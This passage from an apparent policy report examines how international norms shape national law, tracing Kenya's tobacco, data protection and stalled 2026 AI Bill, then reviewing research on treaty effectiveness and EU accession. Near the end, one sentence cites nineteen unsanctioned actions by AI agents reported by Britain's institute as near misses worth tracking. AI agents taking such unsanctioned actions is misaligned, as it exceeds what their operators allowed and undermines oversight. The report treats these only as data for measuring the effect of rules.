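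### Kenya's tobacco law and the courts

Kenya signed and ratified the tobacco treaty in June 2004, and parliament passed the Tobacco Control Act in 2007. The treaty probably helped, judging by what interviewees told the treaty's expert group about industry pressure before ratification, and by how closely the health ministry's 2014 regulations follow the treaty's guidelines on industry interference.

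British American Tobacco's Kenyan subsidiary challenged the regulations in April 2015, before they took effect. It argued that the ministry had not consulted the public properly, and it objected to a yearly contribution worth 2 percent of the value of its tobacco products and to the limits on contact between officials and the industry. The High Court upheld most of the regulations in March 2016, and the company lost its appeals to the Court of Appeal in February 2017 and the Supreme Court in November 2019. The Kenya Tobacco Control Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, took part in the Supreme Court case.

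Domestic institutions therefore decided the outcome, though they helped both sides. Kenya's constitution gave the treaty legal force, but it also requires public participation in lawmaking, and the company based one of its main arguments on that requirement. The regulations survived because the health ministry defended them before independent judges for more than four years. With a weaker ministry or a compliant court, Kenya could have ended up with only the 2007 Act under the same treaty.

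### The Data Protection Act

The Data Protection Act took effect in November 2019, eighteen months after the GDPR. Its wording clearly shows European influence. Like the GDPR, the Act requires firms to report a data breach within 72 hours, restricts decisions made by a machine alone and limits transfers of personal data abroad. The government also hoped that the law would attract technology investment.

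Kenya also had strong domestic reasons to pass the Data Protection Act. The constitution protects privacy, but earlier bills had stalled for years. In 2019 the government began collecting fingerprints and other personal details for a national identity scheme, Huduma Namba, and rights groups sued, partly because Kenya had no data protection law. Parliament passed the Act while the case was pending. In January 2020 the High Court held that the scheme could go ahead only once the government had adequate rules in place. The GDPR probably explains what the Act contains better than why parliament finally passed it.

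Kenya's drafters set much lower penalties than those in the GDPR. The GDPR caps its largest fines at €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kenya's cap is 5 million shillings (about $38,000) or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is lower. That may be reasonable for a small clinic, but it is trivial for a multinational. The drafters may have been adapting the law to an economy of small firms or weakening it, and the text alone doesn't show which.

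Unlike many copied institutions, the regulator uses its powers. The first data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, took office in November 2020. In September 2023 her office fined a digital lender that had misused people's contact details, a Nairobi nightspot that had published a customer's photograph, and a school that had published pictures of children without their parents' consent. The fines totalled about 9.4 million shillings.

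Worldcoin, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scanned Kenyans' irises in return for cryptocurrency. The commissioner told it to stop in May 2023, but scanning continued until the government suspended the project that August. In May 2025, after Kenyan rights groups sued, the High Court ordered the company to delete the data. The commissioner could deal with a school without help but needed ministers, campaigners and judges to deal with a foreign technology company. An AI regulator would probably face the same problem.

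### Trade talks and the AI network

Kenya and the EU opened talks on an adequacy decision in May 2024, more than four years after the Act was passed. The talks cannot have prompted the Act, although the hope of such a decision may have. They could still affect how Kenya enforces it, because the Commission examines practice as well as legislation. The EU and Kenya signed an economic partnership agreement in December 2023, and it took effect in July 2024. It mainly concerns trade in goods, such as Kenyan flowers and tea.

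The United States began negotiating a free trade agreement with Kenya in July 2020. Its published aims included stopping governments from demanding companies' source code. The Biden administration replaced those talks in 2022 with a looser partnership that included digital trade, but neither had produced an agreement when Biden left office. Kenya was not among the ten countries that had concluded reciprocal trade agreements with Washington by August 2026. American pressure against AI rules is therefore possible, but no agreement contained a clause that could have blocked Kenya's AI Bill.

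Kenya was the only African founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, and it joined without a comparable institute of its own. The ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi, trains Africans to work on severe risks from AI, so Kenya also has the kind of local experts that Haas considered important. It is hard to find public evidence that either the network or ILINA changed a provision of Kenyan law.

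### From the AI strategy to the AI Bill

Some Kenyans sought AI legislation before the government had an AI strategy. In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya proposed a bill to create a professional society with licensing rules for robotics and AI. Okolo and Raji report that critics thought the bill's approach narrow and its enforcement weak. Parliament never passed it.

Kenya's government launched its AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 in March 2025. According to the International Science Council (2026), the strategy aims to turn Kenya from a consumer of AI into a net exporter, and Kenya is drawing on the AI policies of both the EU and the United States. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and the United States does not, so drawing on both left the government free to choose. The strategy leaned towards gradual regulation. According to the accounting firm EY (2025), its plans include a review of existing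 laws on employment, intellectual property and cybercrime.

UNESCO's readiness assessment of Kenya identified gaps in the protection of human rights. *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*, a commentary from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, judges the Bill against that assessment and finds that it addresses some of the gaps and neglects others. The comparison is sensible, but it doesn't show that the Bill's drafters had read the assessment.

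Parliament soon moved faster than the ministry. In June 2025 an MP, Marianne Kitany, introduced a motion for a regulatory framework, citing disinformation, biased algorithms and job losses. The ministry began work on a national AI policy that November. On 19 February 2026 the Senate published the Artificial Intelligence Bill, sponsored by Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, who holds a seat allotted to her party instead of representing a county.

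The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes an AI commissioner who could inspect premises, demand information, summon witnesses and impose fines. The president would appoint the commissioner for a five-year term, with parliament's approval, from three candidates put forward by the Public Service Commission. The office's independence would be limited, because the president could dismiss the commissioner for incompetence on a minister's recommendation. Its money would come from parliament, donations and its own income, with no guaranteed minimum.

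Much of the Bill's structure comes from the EU. The commissioner would sort AI systems into the EU's four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and providers of high-risk systems would have to assess them before release. NTV Kenya's *Nyamu proposes Bill to regulate AI, with Sh5m fine for offenders* says the Bill mirrors the EU's AI Act, and Gichana (2026), in *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, notes that the Bill refers to the Act. On the radio in March, Nyamu, the Bill's sponsor, defended it as a way to close gaps in older laws and said that Kenya needed to follow international practice, according to The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*.

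Other parts are local. Companies would have to assess how an AI system affects jobs and help retrain workers, and public education about AI would reach schools and counties. Anyone who made harmful synthetic media of a person without their consent could go to prison for up to two years. The commissioner's office looks similar to the data protection commissioner's, and the top fine is the same 5 million shillings. Acharya would call this grafting a foreign norm onto a familiar institution.

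The Kenyan Bill also seems in places to adopt the form of regulation without its function. The AI Act lists the practices it prohibits, but the Bill would leave the commissioner to decide which systems pose an unacceptable risk, and CIPIT complains that it gives no clear criteria. *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Onyango, 2026), another analysis from Strathmore, points out that the Bill also sets no deadline for deciding how to measure risk. It recommends extending the Bill explicitly to foreign AI systems that affect people in Kenya. The lack of such a clause is serious for a country that uses models built elsewhere. The digest also mentions no duty to notify the authorities of serious AI incidents.

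### How the Bill stalled

Critics soon argued that Kenya did not need a new regulator. Gichana thought that the central bank and other existing bodies could handle much of the regulation, and that a second layer of oversight would reduce efficiency. *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill should encourage innovation, not suffocate it*, an opinion article in The Standard, warned that a student with a small project could face rules meant for billion-dollar companies. Gichana also recalls that, before the Bill, some people in technology policy had called the government's strategy premature and too influenced by the EU.

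The Bill also had expert supporters. A University of Nairobi briefing (2026) called it necessary because lenders already use algorithms to judge who is creditworthy, while the central bank's 2022 rules on digital lending do not regulate how those algorithms decide. Onyango wanted parliament to make seven amendments and then pass the Bill. CIPIT, at the same university as Onyango, thought Kenya should finish its national policy before making binding rules. Kenya's experts therefore did not agree on what to recommend to the Senate, much as AI experts disagree internationally.

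The Senate's technology committee was due to report on the Bill by 2 May 2026. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in October that the committee had rejected it because the penalties were too harsh and the compliance rules too heavy for a young sector. The committee worried that the fines and possible prison terms would drive local developers out of the market. Onyango had complained that the fine was far too low for multinational companies and had proposed a minimum of 2 percent of revenue, with a separate cap for small firms. Both complaints are reasonable, because a fixed limit of $38,000 could ruin a start-up but have little effect on Google. An amendment like Onyango's would have answered much of the committee's objection.

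A nominated senator's AI bill was competing with a policy that ministers controlled. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill. By then the Cabinet had set up a standing committee on AI, as *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in July. Later that month the technology minister, William Kabogo, opened a public consultation on a draft AI policy (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026).

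Technology companies may have lobbied against the Bill in private, or foreign governments may have objected, but the committee's reported reasons were domestic. Adopting a policy before a law, as the committee prefers, is also a reasonable way to legislate. If the government finishes its policy and then introduces a bill with a comparable regulator, it will be clear that the committee only wanted a better sequence. If the government stops at the policy, Kenya will have one more non-binding text.

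### Influence and sequence

The Bill followed contact with nearly every channel, but the evidence that each channel affected it is uneven.

| Channel | Contact with Kenya | What the Bill's record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | None on AI; Kenya had not signed the Council of Europe's convention by October 2026 | A general aim of alignment with international standards |
| Trade with the EU | Adequacy talks and a partnership agreement | References to the AI Act, but no stated trade motive |
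| Trade with the US | Talks since 2020 | No documented effect |
| International organisation | UNESCO's readiness assessment | Commentators cite it; the digest does not |
| Experts | Network of safety institutes, ILINA, universities | University comments after publication |
| Campaigns and courts | Petition over high-risk AI | A court order 13 days before publication |

Only the AI Act's influence on the text is well documented, and even there Nyamu's remarks suggest admiration or convenience more than pressure from a large market. Legislators can cite a law without having studied how it works, so references to a foreign model, which Zhang would count as a sign of learning, may not show it. The four risk levels, which have no criteria, look more like emulation than learning.

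The court order came before the Bill, but its influence on the Bill is unproven. iAfrica reports that on 6 February the High Court responded to an urgent petition, which argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. The Bill appeared less than two weeks later. Drafting must have begun before the order, because a text that sets out a regulator's appointment, budget and offences takes longer than that to write. The petition may have sped up publication, and the petitioners and the senator may simply have been reacting to the same deepfakes and lending apps.

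Kenya's membership of the safety network and the readiness assessment both came before the Bill, and could have made Kenyan officials more interested in AI risks. But the Bill's sponsor was a senator, and the officials with most contact with the network and UNESCO worked in the executive, which was developing the rival policy. If the network or UNESCO influenced anything, it may have been that policy. Comparing its draft with UNESCO's recommendations would be a better test than looking for the influence of either in the Bill.

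### What a single country can show

Kenya's AI Bill supports the sceptics, because a domestic committee stopped it even though foreign models and advice were plentiful. The tobacco law is evidence against a strong version of their view, because ratifying the treaty seems to have broken a deadlock that domestic politics had not resolved. The treaty then worked through Kenyan institutions, as Simmons would expect. Domestic politics settled the outcome in both cases, but an outside commitment had changed those politics in the tobacco case.

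The sceptics' view also risks being impossible to disprove, since some domestic interest or weakness can explain almost any result afterwards. It becomes testable if sceptics specify in advance which ministry has to want the rule and who can block it. The health ministry wanted the tobacco regulations and defended them in court, while no ministry backed the AI Bill. It is therefore reasonable to predict that an AI law sponsored by Kabogo's ministry would get further than Nyamu's, even with much the same text.

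Kenya's tobacco case shows how channels can combine. A treaty supplied the rules, the constitution gave them force, a ministry wrote them into regulations and a campaign coalition helped to defend them. The case doesn't show how much each contributed, because Kenya never had one without the others. It also doesn't show how the channels would rank in other states. Kenya has independent courts, active universities and an unusually prominent role in AI diplomacy, and a state such as Laos may lack all three.

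Comparing Kenya with similar countries would help test this view. Nigeria, unlike Kenya, was not a founding member of the safety network, but its House of Representatives combined four AI bills, which passed their second reading in December 2024. Okolo and Raji note that one of these bills would require companies to assess risks but does not use the EU's risk levels. By the end of July 2026 neither country had a comprehensive AI law, so membership of the network had not been enough to produce one in Kenya.

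## Does adopting a norm change what a state does?

Kenya or Nigeria could pass an AI law without changing how any hospital uses AI. Advocates of treaties expect a formal commitment to change what a government does, while sceptics suspect that the governments that commit are mostly those that already meant to act. Researchers have tried to settle this by comparing states that adopted a rule with states that did not, but governments choose which rules to adopt, so differences between the two groups may not be caused by the rule.

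### How a useless treaty can look effective

Suppose that 50 of 100 states already plan a reform when a treaty on the subject opens for ratification. These states find ratification easy, so 45 of them ratify. Of the 50 states with no plan, 15 ratify anyway, perhaps to please an ally. Every state that planned the reform carries it out and no other state does, so the treaty has no effect.

| | Planned the reform | Had no plan | Total | Share that reform |
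|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified | 45 | 15 | 60 | 75% |
| Did not ratify | 5 | 35 | 40 | 12.5% |

A researcher who sees only which states ratified and which reformed would find ratifiers six times as likely to reform as non-ratifiers. If the researcher could also see which states planned to reform, the apparent effect of ratification would disappear, because the states with plans all reform with or without the treaty and the others never do.

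Researchers can rarely see states' plans, so they control for things that tend to accompany them, such as income or democracy. Even a fairly good control can leave most of the false effect in place. Suppose that 40 of the 50 states that planned the reform, and 10 of the 50 that did not, promised it at the last election, and that the promise had no separate influence on whether they ratified. Among states that made the promise, 92 percent of ratifiers and 36 percent of non-ratifiers reform. Among states that did not, the figures are 43 and 3 percent. Comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers within each group shrinks the gap in reform rates from 62.5 points to an average of about 48.

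Selection can also hide a real effect. If signing a treaty brings praise and has no downside, governments that torture prisoners may be especially keen to sign it. Its members would then have poor records on torture even if the treaty reduced torture in some of them.

High compliance rates are weak evidence that a treaty changed what states do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states often comply because they wrote a treaty that asks for little more than they would have done without it.

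### A currency rule at the International Monetary Fund

Real data on a currency rule show a gap nearly as large as the one in the invented example. A member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as an importer buying dollars to pay a foreign supplier. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) examined up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, compared with 76 percent for other countries.

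Simmons, who later wrote the main defence of human rights treaties, had studied the same rule in 2000. After controlling for economic conditions, she estimated that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein suspected that this estimate was still too high, and there was good reason to think so, since many countries lifted their restrictions before signing. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before signature. The IMF usually encouraged members to lift their restrictions before urging them to sign.

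Von Stein therefore estimated signing and restricting together. Some countries sign although their economic figures make signing unlikely, and also restrict payments less than those figures predict. Something unmeasured probably explains both, such as a finance minister who believes in open markets. The method estimates how closely the unmeasured influences on the two decisions are related and removes their contribution from the treaty's apparent effect. After this correction, the treaty's estimated effect was a reduction of 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost nothing from the second year on. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the ordinary estimate.

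On this account, the treaty mostly screens countries. Qualifying to sign takes enough effort to keep out governments that would not comply, so investors can treat a signature as evidence that a country will comply, even though signing does not change its policy much.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. A government that has staked its reputation on a promise has more to lose by breaking it in a crisis. They also thought a treaty could cause some of the policy change that comes before signature, since a government may change its policy so that it can sign.

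Their technical objection was serious because one variable in von Stein's model identified signatories almost perfectly, and the method cannot produce a valid estimate when that happens. They also reran the model without the correction for selection. The first-year effect was then 14 points, compared with 10 in their replication with the correction, so selection explained little of the disagreement. Most of it came from other choices, especially how to account for the time since a country last had restrictions.

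Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that signed with similar countries that did not. The countries in each pair had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and were similar in openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which served as signs of political will. Signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the year after signing. But the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 4 to 43 points, and, as in the studies of trade agreements, matching does not account for unmeasured differences between countries.

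Both sides find some effect soon after a country opens up, but disagree about how large it is and how long it lasts. They had good data because the IMF records which members restrict payments. Torture is harder to study because governments that use it try to hide it.

### Ratification and repression

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas of human rights law. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that had not, as one would expect if countries with better records were simply more likely to ratify. But once Hathaway allowed for other influences on a country's record, ratification was often associated with worse ratings than expected, except mainly in fully democratic countries. On torture, even the simple comparison showed almost no difference. Hathaway wrote in an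 essay for general readers that ratifiers of the torture convention, which included Algeria, China and Turkey, were nearly impossible to tell apart from other countries by their practices.

Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying a treaty also lets a government express a position. When nobody enforces the treaty, the government risks little by ratifying, and doing so may even reduce pressure for real reform.

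*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) describes a "paradox of empty promises" in human rights treaties. Governments often ratified them as window dressing, an example of decoupling, and some became more repressive afterwards. Yet the growing legitimacy of human rights also strengthened campaigners, and their links abroad were associated with better practice. A dictator might therefore win praise for signing a treaty and later face activists who cite it. *Justice Lost!* (2007), by the same authors, focused on the most repressive states and concluded that the treaties make no difference where people need them most.

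These studies largely agree that treaties do little in settled dictatorships, but they disagree about settled democracies. Hathaway found better results there, while Simmons found the largest gains in countries between dictatorship and democracy.

A measurement problem may explain why ratification sometimes seemed to do harm. Researchers mostly build their human rights ratings from yearly reports by monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argues that these monitors have become stricter over time, which conceals real improvement.

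A hypothetical case shows how a country's torture record can get worse while torture falls. A police force tortures 100 people in 1985, and monitors find 20 percent of the cases, so they report 20. By 2005 the force tortures 60 people, but monitors find half of the cases and report 30. Torture has fallen by 40 percent, while reported cases have risen by half. More countries had ratified by 2005, so the stricter reporting applies mostly to ratifiers.

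Fariss re-estimated the ratings to account for changes in monitors' standards and found that ratification is associated with better practice on average. The correction relies partly on records of large-scale killings, assuming that standards for these changed less. Fewer massacres need not mean less torture, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even a perfect correction would not show that ratification caused the better practice, because countries that ratify and then behave well might have done so without the treaty.

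AI incident reports will have the same problem. A government that starts requiring them will record more incidents the following year, even if its hospitals and banks have become safer.

### Did the tobacco treaty reduce smoking?

Tobacco researchers can measure cigarette consumption in a way that monitors cannot easily distort, because governments record how many cigarettes companies make, import and sell. Many new laws came after the tobacco treaty, but that does not show that the treaty made people smoke less.

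Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, used cigarette consumption records from 71 countries, which account for over 95 percent of the world total. Nearly every country had joined the treaty, so the researchers compared each group of countries with its own past. They used an interrupted time series, which means fitting a trend to the years before an event and checking whether the figures jump or change direction afterwards.

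Global consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and it did not fall faster after governments adopted the treaty in 2003. Hoffman and colleagues got much the same result when they moved the starting date to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the treaty became binding on each country. Leaving out China made no difference.

They also used each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development to forecast how much its people would have smoked after 2003. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while adults in poorer countries were smoking over 500 more, a difference the world average did not show. The simpler trend method showed no significant break for high-income countries as a group, but it did show a faster decline in Europe.

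Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies moved their marketing from strictly regulated countries to lax ones. If so, the treaty may have shifted some of the harm to poorer countries. Rising incomes could produce the same pattern by making cigarettes more affordable. EU membership rules, rather than the treaty, could explain the European decline, since the EU required strict tobacco control from new members and ten countries joined in 2004.

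*Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) found a much more favourable result. It covered smoking among people under 25, the age when most smokers start, and quitting among people aged 45 to 59. Ten years after ratification, there were about 24 million fewer young smokers than earlier trends implied, a drop of 15.5 percent, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 0.4 to 47.6 million. The share of middle-aged smokers who had quit was 1.8 percent higher than expected, or about 2 million more quitters.

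| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 71, including China | 170, excluding China |
| Outcome | Cigarettes per adult | Smokers aged 10–24; quitting at ages 45–59 |
| Data | Production, trade and sales records | Surveys, with gaps filled by a statistical model |
| Starting date | 2003, with other dates as checks | Each country's year of ratification |
| Earlier trend | From 1970 | Ten years before ratification |
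| Overall result | No faster decline | Fewer young smokers, slightly more quitting |
| Best results | High-income and European countries | Low-income countries |

Paraje and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the dates Hoffman and colleagues used. They point out that only five countries ratified in 2003, and that smoking in the 1970s is a poor guide to trends thirty years later. The criticism is fair, but Hoffman and colleagues also tested each country's own ratification date and still found no effect.

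The difference in the outcomes the two studies measured probably matters more. Teenagers smoke a small share of the world's cigarettes, so a fall in the number who start could take decades to show up in sales. Meanwhile, existing smokers may buy more as their incomes rise. Both studies could therefore be right.

The data differ, which is a reason for caution about the favourable result. Hoffman, Mammone and colleagues (2019), in *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015*, warn that filling gaps with a model smooths the figures and removes the sudden breaks that this method is meant to detect. Paraje and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report similar results for the 65 countries with the most surveys.

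The largest estimated effect also rests on a doubtful forecast. In low-income countries, smoking among under-25s was 8.7 percent before ratification, 8.6 percent in the year of ratification and 8.2 percent afterwards. Yet it is estimated to have ended up 37 percent below the earlier trend. This implies that, without the treaty, a rate that had barely changed would have climbed to about 12 or 13 percent within ten years. That is possible if tobacco companies were about to expand there, but curved trends projected ten years ahead can easily be wrong. The estimate of 1,000 fewer cigarettes in rich countries also depends on a forecast.

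In the favourable study, the number of young smokers fell 28 percent below trend in the 23 countries that raised the tax share of the cigarette price by at least 10 percentage points, and about 12 percent below trend in the others. The tax increases may explain the difference, as older evidence would suggest, but governments more committed to reducing smoking may also have taken more measures of every kind. If tax was the cause, the treaty deserves little credit, since Hiilamo and Glantz found no sign that earlier ratification led to high taxes.

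New laws could also have had little effect on smoking because enforcement was weak. Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade*, reviewed 128 studies and found that tax rises, smoking bans and warnings reduce smoking, but that most countries enforced such rules poorly. By 2014, only 5 of 130 reporting parties had set up programmes to train people in tobacco control.

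These choices would be harder in an evaluation of AI rules. South Korea's framework act took effect in January 2026, about three years after generative AI reached the public, so there is no ten-year trend to extend. Companies may also respond to a draft, a vote or the first fine, so the evaluation could start from any of several dates. If a developer uses weaker safeguards in countries without rules, comparing those countries with South Korea would exaggerate the law's benefit, because part of the gap would be harm that had moved there from South Korea.

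### Treaties in general, and treaties with penalties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Poirier and others, 2022) synthesises the quantitative research on treaties among more than two countries. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, in which Hoffman describes the project, it took ten years, searched 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations. The statistical analysis used the 82 higher-quality evaluations.

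These studies measured things as different as tariffs and torture, so Hoffman and his co-authors converted each result into a common unit, the Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. An effect of 2 points with a standard error of 1 gives a Z of 2, roughly where researchers start to call a result statistically significant. Four times as much data would typically halve the standard error, so the same effect would give a Z of 4. A high Z can therefore come from having a lot of data as well as from a strong treaty.

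In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found consistent evidence that treaties achieved their aims only in trade and finance. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The UN convention on children's rights had the worst results, with poorer human rights practice and more child labour. One of the largest improvements in child labour came with a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

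Trade treaties probably work better than most, since partners can retaliate. But trade researchers also have data on thousands of pairs of countries every year, which raises their Z-statistics. The result on children's rights deserves particular caution because nearly every country joined that convention within a few years, leaving researchers few non-members to compare them with.

Outside trade and finance, Poirier and Hoffman found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which requires national reports and an oversight body but sets no penalty for a state that ignores it. The finding also seems to conflict with the evidence that peer grades helped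 the Paris Principles to spread. The explanation may be that grades influence how governments design an institution, while their synthesis mostly measures results such as less pollution or less torture.

Selection could also explain some of the apparent effect of enforcement. States may accept penalties only in treaties they expect to keep, and those treaties would look effective even if nobody ever used the penalties. On the other hand, states have little reason to include penalties in a treaty that asks nothing of them. On this evidence, enforcement is probably worth including in a future AI treaty, but it is unclear how much it would add.

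The synthesis also found that effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that negotiating a treaty may change governments more than its legal force does. The countries von Stein studied reformed before they signed, which suggests another explanation. A study that measures from signature would count reforms that were already under way.

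Most AI safety norms are weaker than any of these treaties because they are voluntary. The World Health Organization's code on recruiting health workers from abroad is a reasonable comparison because it calls on rich countries to limit a practice that benefits them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four high-income countries, eleven months and four years after governments adopted the code. Both times, most interviewees said the code had not significantly changed policy. This suggests that time alone does not make a voluntary rule effective, though the result may not apply to AI guidelines that a government wants for its own reasons.

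### Privacy regulators outside the EU

Data protection offers a more direct test because privacy regulators leave a record of fines and orders. Greenleaf's count of 172 countries with privacy laws measures only adoption. Several countries outside the EU took years to issue a penalty under their laws.

| Country | Law passed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2013 | Regulator in office from late 2016, able to enforce from July 2021, first fine in July 2023 (5 million rand, on the justice department) |
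| Brazil | 2018 | First fine in July 2023 (14,400 reais, on a small telemarketing firm) |
| Thailand | 2019 | Full effect postponed to June 2022, first large fine in August 2024 (7 million baht, on an online retailer) |
| Indonesia | 2022 | The agency that the law requires did not exist when the transition period ended in October 2024 |

A researcher who judged South Africa's law after five years would have called it a failure, but that judgement would have been out of date by 2023. The AI laws of the EU, Vietnam and Kazakhstan are all less than five years old, so it may be too early to judge their effects.

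Some of these regulators have since affected AI developers. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users more clearly what it was doing and how to object. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns. Downloads resumed in April.

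Selection is less of a problem when the evidence is regulators' orders. Brazil's authority exists because of the 2018 law, so without that law the order to Meta would not have happened in that form. A court or consumer agency might have tried something similar, but probably more slowly. A fall in smoking, by contrast, could have many causes. However, orders show only what a regulator did, not whether Brazilians have more privacy as a result.

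The cases also show why counting regulators is a poor way to measure enforcement. Indonesia would not be counted, while South Africa would have been counted from 2016, nearly five years before its regulator could enforce the law. A better record would give each regulator's staff, budget and decisions each year, and the share of its fines that companies paid. Kenya's commissioner, who fined a school but needed help from courts and ministers against Worldcoin, would score well on some of these measures and badly on others.

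### Records that could settle the question for AI

Existing AI surveys cannot show whether rules change behaviour, because Adams and colleagues count even a workshop as implementation. To find out, governments would have to record the same outcomes before and after they adopt a rule. The obvious outcomes to record are serious incidents, tests and official orders, though each needs some care.

Reported incidents are the most tempting measure and the easiest to misread, for the reason Fariss gives. Pairing them with a check that does not depend on reporting would partly solve this problem. For example, a university could ask the chatbots that clinics use the same 1,000 medical questions, in the local languages, twice a year. If reports rose while dangerous answers fell, that would suggest that reporting had improved and that the systems had become safer.

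The useful figure for tests is how often a result led a ministry or company to delay, change or cancel an AI system, because a rule can easily produce hundreds of tests that everyone passes. When a state issues an order to a company, someone has to check later whether the company complied.

The figures then need a comparison with similar countries that did not adopt the rule. Suppose that dangerous answers fall from 10 to 6 percent in the adopting country and from 10 to 8 percent in its neighbour, because the models themselves improved. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two changes:

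(6 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −2 percentage points

The calculation assumes that both countries would have improved equally without the rule. This assumption can be badly wrong, as with the countries Von Stein studied, which changed course about four years before signing. Figures from several years before adoption would show whether the adopter was already improving faster than its neighbour.

The effect of adopting a norm is easiest to see in states whose governments did not choose when to adopt it. EU member states come close, because the AI Act binds both governments that wanted such a law and governments that would never have passed one themselves. If the less enthusiastic governments began to test AI systems and issue orders as often as the others, enthusiasm could hardly explain it. A rule that a court forces on a reluctant government would be similarly useful evidence.

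Comparisons like this cannot show whether a rule prevents a catastrophe that has never happened. The best substitute is to track near misses, such as the nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents that Britain's institute reported, as long as testers look for them in the same way each year.

Governments would also have to start collecting data early. Hoffman, Mammone and colleagues needed fourteen research assistants and two years to reconstruct cigarette figures that no treaty had obliged governments to publish, and they recommend that international agreements require governments to publish such data. The conference of the parties to the AI convention could ask for standard figures in the first national reports. Kenya could start without waiting for this. Its AI Bill is stalled, so a ministry that began recording incidents and tests now could have several years of figures before any law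 takes effect.

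## Does the change last when pressure or funding ends?

A ministry that begins recording AI incidents now may stop when a new minister arrives or a foreign grant runs out. Advocates of treaties and trade conditions expect binding commitments to be hard for a state to reverse, while advocates of expert networks and campaigns expect people who believe in a rule to keep it going. AI rules are too new to show who is right, but in older fields outside support or pressure has sometimes ended on a known date. Eight countries of Central and Eastern Europe, for example, spent years changing laws and creating offices to join the European Union. When they joined on 1 May 2004, the EU lost its strongest means of pressure over them.

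### The bargain before membership

*Governance by conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) studies how the EU passed its rules on to candidate countries and describes accession as a bargain. The EU sets conditions and promises membership as the reward. A government accepts if the reward is worth more to it than the domestic cost, such as losing an election or angering a powerful ministry. If it refuses, the EU usually just withholds the reward. The bargain works best when the reward is large and near, the conditions are clear, the domestic cost is low, and the government believes the EU will admit countries that comply and exclude those that don't.

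As a rough formula, a government adopts a rule when:

credibility × value of the reward > domestic cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that membership is worth 100 to a government, which sees an 80 percent chance that the EU will keep its promise. The offer is then worth 80, enough for the government to pass a reform with a burden of 60. After accession, the government already has the reward, so only the penalty for backsliding counts. If there is a 90 percent chance that the EU would impose a fine worth 10, the threat is worth 9. A rule with a burden of 3 will survive, but the reform with a burden of 60 is in danger.

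Credibility also matters before a country joins the EU. In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017), Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier point to Turkey and Macedonia, where democracy improved while membership looked likely and declined when it no longer did. Greece had blocked Macedonia's negotiations in a dispute over the country's name, so the promise of membership became less credible for reasons that had little to do with Macedonia's reforms.

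### Which reforms outlived accession

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier warned in 2005 that EU candidates had often adopted rules superficially and might stop or reverse implementation once they became members. Outcomes varied by type of reform.

| Reform | What the EU could do after accession | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Single-market law | Take the government to court and seek fines | Most new members broke it less often than old members |
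| Equality law and the bodies that enforce it | Take the government to court and seek fines | Good in Hungary, Lithuania and Slovenia, worse in the Czech Republic |
| Professional civil service | Offer training money and exchanges | Continued in the Baltic states, dismantled in three countries |
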